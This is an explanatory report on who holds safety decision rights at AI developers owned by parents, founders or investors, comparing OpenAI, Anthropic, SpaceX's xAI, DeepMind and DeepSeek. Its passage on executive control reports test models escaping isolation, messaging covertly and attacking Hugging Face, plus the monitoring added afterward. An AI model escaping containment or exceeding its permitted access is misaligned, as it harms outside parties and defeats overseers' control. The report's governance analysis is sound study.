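# Who controls safety decisions at AI developers owned by parent companies and investors

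## Which safety decisions are at stake, and who owns the companies that make them

Most of the companies that build the largest AI models answer to someone other than the staff who train and test the models. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which now makes the Grok chatbot. This matters to the staff mainly when they disagree with the people above them about whether a model is safe. Suppose a new model is ready for customers, but one of its testers objects that it gave usable help with breaking into computer networks. She wants another month to work on the safeguards, and the owner wants to release the model this week. This report examines who makes the final decision in such cases.

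*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes OpenAI's written process for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in then makes the decision, so a tester's objection is only advisory. A committee of the nonprofit parent can step in. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a more complex ownership structure, but Stokel-Walker found no clear answer about who makes this decision in the prospectus it gave investors before listing its shares in November 2026. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

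### The decisions

Release attracts most of the attention, but a company makes other safety decisions earlier. It decides whether to start a training run and, perhaps, whether to stop it. A large run occupies expensive hardware for weeks or months, so stopping it has an obvious cost, and the decision rests on early test results that only a few people in the company may be able to interpret. The company then decides whether staff may use the finished model internally before any customer does. A rule that covers only release would not apply to this decision, even though the company may give the model access to its own code and research systems, where it could do damage before release.

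A developer that releases a model by running it on its own servers can watch how people use it and can withdraw it later. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, gives up that control, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes weights, so its decision to release a model is close to final. Its V4 model of April 2026 was the largest yet released with published weights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026).

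Developers that keep their model weights private have to decide how much security to put around them. Good security costs money and slows research because fewer people can access the model, and outsiders have almost no way to judge whether a company's security is adequate.

When something goes wrong, the company has to decide whether to tell a regulator, the people harmed, or the public, and how soon. The engineers who found the fault may want to publish it, but an owner in the middle of a funding round may prefer to wait.

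Budgets also affect safety, though few people would call them safety decisions. They determine how many testers there are and how much computing time the testers get. A committee with the power to halt a release will rarely use it if nobody funded the test that would have revealed the danger. The company can also change its safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Whoever can rewrite the framework can raise a threshold so that the company complies with it.

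### Five kinds of right

Control over any of these decisions takes several forms, and different people can hold each one. The simplest is the right to decide, which lets its holder make something happen by approving it. A veto can stop what others have decided but cannot start anything, so it is no use for getting safety research funded. The right to appoint and remove the people who decide affects decisions indirectly and slowly. The term *decision right* covers these three powers. The right to be informed gives no power over the outcome, but the other rights are of little use without it, since nobody can veto a release they have not heard about. The right to change the rules allows its holder to reassign all the other rights.

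At OpenAI, several parties hold these rights. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained when she reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the business's board and receives all the information its directors regularly share, but he is not a member and has no vote. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice by itself does not let her stop a change, but she may have other legal means of objecting, because under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit.

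Now suppose the tester works at Anthropic and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust agree with her. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. But they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and wait for the new majority to overrule Amodei, and customers could have the model well before that happened.

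### Parents, shares and duties

The operating company is the legal entity that employs the staff and trains and releases the models. A parent company holds enough votes in another company to choose its board. The parent normally controls that company indirectly, by electing directors who appoint a chief executive to run it from day to day. A parent can have complete control in this sense without knowing about a particular test result.

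Shares usually carry both economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Voting rights are a say in shareholder decisions, above all who sits on the board. AI developers have separated these rights in several ways. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026), but it appoints no directors because only the nonprofit can. Google and Facebook used a more common method, creating shares with extra votes for their founders before going public, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* recounts.

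Anthropic has gone furthest in separating control from ownership. Amazon and Google hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them, while the two special shares that control board elections carry no economic rights (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). One of those special shares gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote. Their ordinary shares, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion. Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth of it.

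In China, DeepSeek reached a similar result by other means. When it first took outside money, in June 2026, private investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. The Decoder reported that only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its votes. Liang's own stake was 67.4% after another funding round in November, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

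Stock exchanges call a listed company "controlled" when one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, and such a company may skip some rules on director independence. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX needs no majority of independent directors and no independent committees for pay and nominations. It needs only an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. An audit committee mainly oversees the accounts, so this one compulsory check has little to do with whether a model is safe.

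Controlled companies can still choose to follow the ordinary rules. Meta is a controlled company because its chief executive holds a majority of the votes, but Dastin and colleagues note that most of its directors are independent. Anthropic is also a controlled company, because of the trust's power over the board. It uses the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominating and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intended to rely on the exemptions and that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering.

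Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the company and, depending on its legal form, to its owners or its mission, regardless of who elects them. A director is not supposed to vote simply as the person who appointed her wishes, which is another reason why choosing a board differs from making its decisions. In an ordinary company, the duty is largely to serve the shareholders' financial interest. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a broader duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the usual version, in which the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

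OpenAI's business is also a PBC, but its commitments to Delaware require its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. If the tester's objection came before both boards, Anthropic's directors could hold back the model but would have to consider what the delay cost investors, while OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that cost. This difference matters only if the objection reaches the board, and at OpenAI the chief executive makes the first decision.

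### Who elects the board and who owns the shares

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Percentages carry a date where later share sales have probably changed them.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who holds the economic stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (parent: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation) | The Foundation appoints and removes every director | The Foundation, 26%, and Microsoft, roughly 27%, as of October 2025; other investors | Delaware Department of Justice; Stokel-Walker; HotHardware |
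| Anthropic (no parent) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three | Public shareholders and the co-founders; Amazon and Google through non-voting shares | Anthropic; Stokel-Walker; Lichtenberg |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (within SpaceX) | Musk, through his majority of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX's shareholders, including Musk | SpaceX |
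| Google DeepMind (within Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; the founders' shares carry extra votes | Alphabet's shareholders | Mint |
| Meta (no parent) | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Meta's shareholders, including Zuckerberg | Dastin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | Liang, as majority holder; the state AI fund also has votes | Liang, 67.4%; outside investors | Bloomberg; The Decoder |

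Anthropic has no parent company, but it belongs in the comparison because its voting power and ownership are split. The trust that picks most of the board has no economic stake, and the investors cannot outvote the founders. Meta has no parent either, but Mark Zuckerberg is both its chief executive and its controlling voter, so a tester who objects to a model he wants released cannot appeal to an owner above him.

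The OpenAI percentages are the least certain figures in the table. In February 2026 the company announced a funding round of up to $110 billion with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Microsoft did not take part, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'* (2026). New shares normally reduce the percentage held by anyone who does not buy them, so Microsoft's is probably lower now. The Foundation's may be too, although Stokel-Walker still gave 26% in November. The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Its wealth does, so the body that is supposed to put safety first gets richer as the business grows. Its interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity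 and Share Rights* (2026).

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has come more through contracts than through shares. Under an older agreement, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology as soon as OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). HotHardware reports that the October 2025 agreement gave that judgement to an independent panel of experts instead of OpenAI's board, an important change that can't be seen from share classes alone.

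SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. In May, Musk wrote that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that the business took its new name in July. If the legal steps have followed Musk's announcement, xAI is no longer a separate operating company, and SpaceX's board is the only one above the people who build Grok.

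Musk still controlled more than 82% of SpaceX's votes in December, according to Yeni Safak's *Tesla board chair says no merger deal yet with SpaceX*. The row may soon need rewriting, because SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla are discussing a merger. Musk, who runs both, says he has recused himself from the talks. However, *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that SpaceX has said a deal would need his approval.

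DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded. High-Flyer paid for the laboratory until the June round, but Liang, rather than the fund, was its legal owner. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) describes a registry filing from April 2026 in which Liang held 34% himself and a partnership he controlled held the remaining 66%. His present 67.4% may understate his voting power, since the private investors in the June round came in through a partnership that he manages. The only outside investor known to have its own vote is an arm of the Chinese state.

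## The case for control by the owner or parent company

Suppose the tester's objection reaches the owner, and he overrules her and releases the model. He would probably say that he has more at stake than she does, because her salary stays the same whether she was right or wrong. Waiting would have cost him a month of sales if she was wrong, and if she was right, his company pays the damages and his shares fall.

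Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave this argument its standard form in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). Contracts fix most of what lenders and employees receive, and shareholders get whatever is left. Easterbrook and Fischel thought shareholders should have the votes because they therefore gain from good decisions and lose from bad ones. This reasoning fits a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary better than it fits a founder with extra votes, because someone with most of the votes and a small stake mainly risks other people's money.

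Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may have a very valuable plan but be unable to prove its value to investors. If they could remove him, they might do so after a few bad quarters, before the plan had time to work. Investors who buy shares with weaker voting rights accept in advance that they cannot remove him. Applied to AI, the argument is that a founder whom nobody can dismiss can hold back a dangerous model even while a competitor takes his customers, though the same control also lets him release one.

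Elon Musk has made a similar case for himself. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He said this would give him influence but still let other shareholders overturn him. At SpaceX he has more than three times that share of the votes, so other shareholders cannot overturn him.

Defenders of owner control also doubt that the alternative works. Mint's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, an essay mostly critical of founder control, concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had good governance on paper, including independent directors and risk committees.

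A laboratory with large losses needs someone to pay for its training runs and security. SpaceX put about $20 billion into xAI in 2025, around 60% of its capital spending, according to Techyes (2026). SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it expected another $74.4 billion from its share offering, partly for AI computing. A parent that pays for the hardware can reasonably ask to decide what runs on it. It can also act quickly, since one person can order a model taken off the servers without waiting for a committee.

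Finally, when a single owner controls safety decisions, a court or regulator knows whom to pursue after an accident, whereas several bodies sharing a decision can blame one another. An owner that is easy to identify isn't necessarily cooperative, though. SpaceX missed a New York City Council hearing on AI safety and testified at a later one in October only after a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, called the testimony "simply unacceptable" in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

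A lawsuit against xAI gives some unexpected support to the case for owner control. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, flouted those directives. Kim also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to the allegations, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. If Kim is right, Musk, the owner, wanted more caution than Ba, who worked under him, but Musk's directives had little effect and he may not have known that Ba was ignoring them.

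### How a parent gets its way

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual starting point. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives a company's board of directors the power to manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A parent company is only a shareholder, so it has no general power to approve or forbid the release of a model, and a subsidiary's chief executive does not break the law by refusing a request from the parent.

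If a subsidiary's leaders refuse the parent's instructions, the refusal is unlikely to last. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove directors without giving a reason, and Delaware lets shareholders act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. A parent that owns all the shares can therefore dismiss the whole board by signing one document, and the new directors can dismiss the chief executive the same day.

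The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are supposed to act for the parent. The leading case is *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1988. Panhandle, a pipeline company, was about to distribute the shares of its subsidiary Anadarko to its own stockholders. Shortly before it did, Anadarko's board, which Panhandle still controlled, changed contracts between the two companies in Panhandle's favour. Once independent, Anadarko sued, arguing that the old directors had owed a duty to the people who were about to become its shareholders. The court disagreed and held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders.

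If the tester works for such a subsidiary, her directors cannot easily argue that the subsidiary has interests separate from the parent's. They can argue that the release would be bad for the parent, and they must refuse instructions to break the law, but they have few other grounds for objecting. If outsiders hold some of the shares, the directors owe duties to those holders too, and a court may examine whether the parent treated them fairly. An owner can also give up part of its power by writing a safety committee or a veto into the subsidiary's charter, but this requires the owner's consent.

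After Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years seeking Google's consent to more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed. One idea had been a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research instead.

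Google had clear reasons to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and most of its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. Under the founders' plan, Google might have kept paying for technology it no longer controlled, while the public and the courts still held it responsible for the results. The founders had no votes to use against Google. Their main bargaining power was that they and their researchers could leave, which matters in a field with few top scientists. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined organisation, but the parent company kept the final decision.

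Outsiders can't easily judge whether the refusal made any later model less safe, because disagreements over releases mostly stay inside the company. Supporters of owner control can say that Google has since funded a great deal of safety research. But that funding doesn't address the founders' worry about what happens when the parent's commercial interest conflicts with the laboratory's judgement.

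### What directors must still watch

An owner can choose the directors, but those directors cannot ignore safety. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up some system for learning about serious problems, and must respond to any they find through it.

For a long time this duty had little effect in practice. That changed in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and that managers had received bad test results that never reached the directors. Because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, the court allowed the suit to proceed, ruling that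 the directors could be liable if the allegations were true.

Boeing's shareholders brought a similar suit after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim, and the directors' insurers later paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it. The money went to the company because the claim was that the directors had harmed Boeing, so the families of the dead had to bring their own cases.

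A developer of large AI models would probably find it hard to argue that model safety is less central to its business than listeria is to an ice cream maker's. So a board that never asks about test results is taking a legal risk. But the duty only requires directors to find out and respond, and it leaves them wide discretion about what to do next. It helps a tester's objection reach the board, but the board can still overrule it. If the board receives the tester's report, discusses it for an hour, records its reasons and releases the model, it has very likely done its duty, even if the decision turns out badly.

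It is also unclear who would enforce it in a subsidiary. A suit of this kind belongs to the company, and normally a shareholder brings it on the company's behalf. A wholly owned subsidiary's only shareholder is its parent, which may have ordered the release. The parent's own shareholders can sometimes sue on the subsidiary's behalf, but they have to get past the boards of both companies.

People outside the company may be able to sue the parent for the harm itself, but ownership alone does not make the parent liable. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about a polluted chemical plant, the US Supreme Court described two ways a parent can be liable. A court can disregard the separation between the companies if the parent has abused it, for example to commit fraud, or the parent can be liable for its own acts if it ran the part of the plant's operations that dealt with pollution. In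 *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court similarly let Zambian villagers sue a British parent over its subsidiary's copper mine, because a parent that takes over or supervises an activity may owe a duty of care to the people it harms.

On the whole, these cases support the owner's argument, because the company that makes the decision pays the damages. They also give a cautious parent a reason to stay out of safety decisions, at least formally. A parent that reviews every test result creates evidence against itself, while one that only sets a tight deadline and a small budget may be harder to sue, even if it did more to cause the accident.

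### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's control of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is the clearest current example of an owner with the final say. He holds roughly 82% of SpaceX's votes, mostly through Class B shares, which have ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public have one. Class B holders alone elect just over half of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. As at Meta, a safety tester has no owner above the chief executive to appeal to.

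The share counts in SpaceX's prospectus imply that Musk would own about 46% of the company after the offering, which is a large stake for a founder with extra votes. This helps the case for his control, because he would bear much of the loss if the company did badly. SpaceX told investors that his stake gave him an economic incentive to help the company succeed.

However, Musk's control doesn't depend on keeping a stake that large. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them. On the same counts, other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could keep slightly more than that number, roughly 4% of the company, sell the rest, and still elect a majority of the board. He may not want to, but nothing obliges him to keep his shares once the temporary limits on selling after the offering end, and SpaceX warned that he might then have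 less incentive to assist it.

The Council of Institutional Investors objected on similar grounds in a letter to the company (CII (2026)), complaining that the extra votes have no end date. It wants such votes to lapse within seven years of a share offering unless each class of shareholder agrees to extend them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) points out that Musk was 54 at the time of the offering, and that someone who trusts him now may not trust him at 84. If he died, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to people who manage his trusts, and the prospectus does not name them. Defending owner control because the current owner takes AI risk seriously therefore depends on the next owner doing so too.

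SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 (Fortune, 2026), which weakens directors' duty to monitor safety. Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders must together hold 3% of the shares to sue directors on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price. In Delaware, a single share can be enough. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX told investors that more challenges could follow.

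Shareholders who cleared that threshold would still have to overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A board that never asked about model safety, the kind of failing at the centre of the Blue Bell case, does not clearly fit any of these. The bylaws also rule out juries and class actions in such disputes.

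A shareholder who only wants a vote on, for example, a safety policy must meet the same 3% minimum, have held the shares for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds about 18% of the votes combined, so the shareholder would have to solicit Musk.

Musk's pay provides another incentive. According to Dastin and colleagues, the goals for his share awards include a market value of up to $7.5 trillion, a Mars colony of at least a million people, and data centres away from Earth with a vast output. None of the goals they list concerns model safety, and delaying Grok would, if anything, make some of them harder to reach.

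In May 2026, a few weeks before the offering, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, a former safety researcher and a former policy adviser at OpenAI, wrote to prospective investors in SpaceX with several AI safety nonprofits. The letter was the first public action by Guidelight AI Standards, a group Adler and Hedley had founded. WIRED reports that the signatories wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models (those near the limit of current ability). This was uncertain because SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If xAI did continue, they argued, it should have to publish a safety and governance plan.

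The signatories based their case mostly on xAI's record. Grok had brought up "white genocide" in answers to users who had not asked about it. It had also produced thousands of sexualised images of women and children, after which at least 37 US attorneys general wrote to the company. The signatories cited a Washington Post report that xAI had two or three people working on safety in January. Hedley told WIRED that xAI's practices were the worst among the leading developers "nearly across the board". The signatories did credit xAI with some improvements, including a wider agreement to let the White House test its models before release.

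They called these problems "unpriced risks", which was a sensible way to approach people about to buy shares. If unsafe models cost the owner money, as the case for owner control assumes, investors should want to know how large the risk is. But these investors would get very few votes. They could decline to buy, or pay less, and hope that Musk noticed the price. They could not appeal to a public purpose in xAI's charter, because xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation before the merger.

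As xAI's parent, SpaceX bears some of the cost of xAI's mistakes. It warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into abusive sexual imagery from xAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. It had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of it perhaps for complaints about Grok, as Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports. That is about 0.03% of SpaceX's value at the offering price, which was nearly $1.8 trillion.

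### When the harm exceeds what the owner can lose

The owner's argument for control depends on the owner bearing the loss, but an owner can bear only a limited amount. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell explained that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

A hypothetical developer worth $50 billion has a single owner, who would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of in a month. The early release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion and that another month of work would prevent. The expected harm is $10 billion, so anyone counting everybody's losses would wait. But the owner can lose at most the $50 billion his company is worth, so his expected loss is $500 million. He correctly judges that this is less than the $1 billion he would gain, and he releases the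 model now.

With these numbers, early release is worthwhile for the owner if the chance of disaster is below 2%, but for society as a whole only if it is below 0.1%. Between those two figures, the owner and the public have conflicting interests even if they agree about the risk. Better testing would not resolve the conflict, because it is over who bears the losses.

Perhaps the best reply for the owner's side is that a rich parent narrows the gap. If SpaceX as a whole were liable for Grok's harms, claims could draw on a company worth far more than $50 billion. Its liability would be clearest if xAI were not a separate legal entity, because SpaceX could not then limit its losses to its investment in a subsidiary. But a company's market value is not all available as cash to pay claims. SpaceX expected to hold about $90 billion in cash after the offering, and a disaster on that scale would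 destroy much of the share price before anyone could collect.

The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should pay for harm the company causes to outsiders out of their own pockets, in proportion to their holdings. Owners could then lose their other wealth as well as their investment. Legislatures have kept limited liability as the general rule.

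Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay in advance for disasters too large to pay for afterwards. In the example, the owner escapes $950 billion of a $1 trillion loss, which at a 1% chance of disaster is an expected $9.5 billion. If early release also carried a 50% chance of a smaller warning accident, extra damages of $19 billion each time would make up the difference. If the chance were only 10%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. The proposal therefore works when warning accidents are common but fails for a disaster that comes without one.

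Insurance could also help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to inspect the safeguards first and can charge a reckless developer more. But insurers limit what they cover, and no ordinary policy would pay out a trillion dollars. Owners can also go without insurance. SpaceX told investors that it carries less than many other companies do, and in some cases none. An owner who would lose only $50 billion in the disaster has no reason to buy cover for the other $950 billion unless someone requires it.

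Damage to its reputation can hurt an owner even without a court case. A developer whose model helps criminals break into hospitals may lose its customers within days, and a founder may care more about his reputation than about money. SpaceX's experience is mildly discouraging. The Grok images brought public anger and investigations on several continents, but SpaceX still completed the largest share offering in history a few months later. Investors may have judged, correctly, that the scandal was small beside the rest of the business. SpaceX's size helps it pay for an accident, but it also makes damage to the AI unit's reputation easier to tolerate, because customers and investors in a large parent company care about its other businesses too.

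## The case for leaving safety decisions to the operating company's executives

An owner who keeps the final say still depends on other people to tell him what the tests found. The operating company's executives are much closer to the tests. If a tester gets the model to help with a break-in, the chief executive can ask her how she did it, ask the engineers whether a month is enough to fix the problem, and decide the same afternoon. A director or trustee usually learns of the problem later, from a summary that the executives approved.

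Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the general argument in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992). Some knowledge is hard to pass on because it is detailed or makes sense only to specialists. A company can either move that knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or give the right to whoever has the knowledge. If it gives away the right, the new holder may use it for their own purposes. The case for executives is therefore strongest where test results are hard to summarise and the executives want roughly what the public wants.

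Test results for large models are hard to summarise. A low score may mean that the model can't do something, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. A director who reads that a model fell below a danger threshold needs to know how hard the testers tried, and few directors could judge whether that was hard enough.

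Safety decisions also come up often. OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, to much more capable agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that only staff use, and to major changes in how people can use an existing model. Some decisions can't wait for a meeting. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of the company, found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The campaign meant this as a criticism, but as long as the committee is part-time and has no staff, that is also a reason to leave urgent decisions to the executives.

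OpenAI introduced this monitoring after models it was testing escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. If specialists struggled to follow what happened, a director with another job has little chance of doing so.

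Executives, like owners, can stop work quickly. Constantin reports that after the break-in, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI handled the weeks before the break-in much less well. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. It realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Its chief scientist,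 Jakub Pachocki, told the press that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did among thousands of other logs. Still, OpenAI continued the tests even though its staff had the knowledge that is supposed to justify executive control.

### How OpenAI decides

At OpenAI, staff test what a model can do and write a Capabilities Report. If the model seems likely to cross one of the framework's danger thresholds, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the planned protections and the risk that would remain. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments. SAG can ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

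At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. This leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership can decide without SAG, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse leadership's decisions.

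As with a single owner, it is clear afterwards who accepted the risk. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The tester could therefore find out whether SAG agreed with her.

SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the chief executive or his delegate again decides. That authority mattered in the summer of 2026. The framework requires OpenAI to stop further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level, and says OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model gets there. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a model the company was about to release, was the first to reach the threshold, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI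 had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Not For Private Gain points out that the published framework was still the April 2025 version, which contains no safeguards for Critical models.

OpenAI can answer that it did specify safeguards. It announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing it uses. The 2025 text does not clearly require the safeguards to appear in the framework itself. This defence may be right, but it means that the executives bound by the rule also decided what counted as following it.

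OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally they would prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear companies write. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It wrote only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, so it is unclear whether SAG sees all of them.

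### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It assigns responsibility mainly to legal entities: OpenAI OpCo LLC for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes, but the document gives them no express veto. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, so the chief executive still decides.

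The two documents differ more on who may change them. SAG, several department heads and the executives can propose changes to the newer framework, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days, a deadline the Preparedness Framework does not set.

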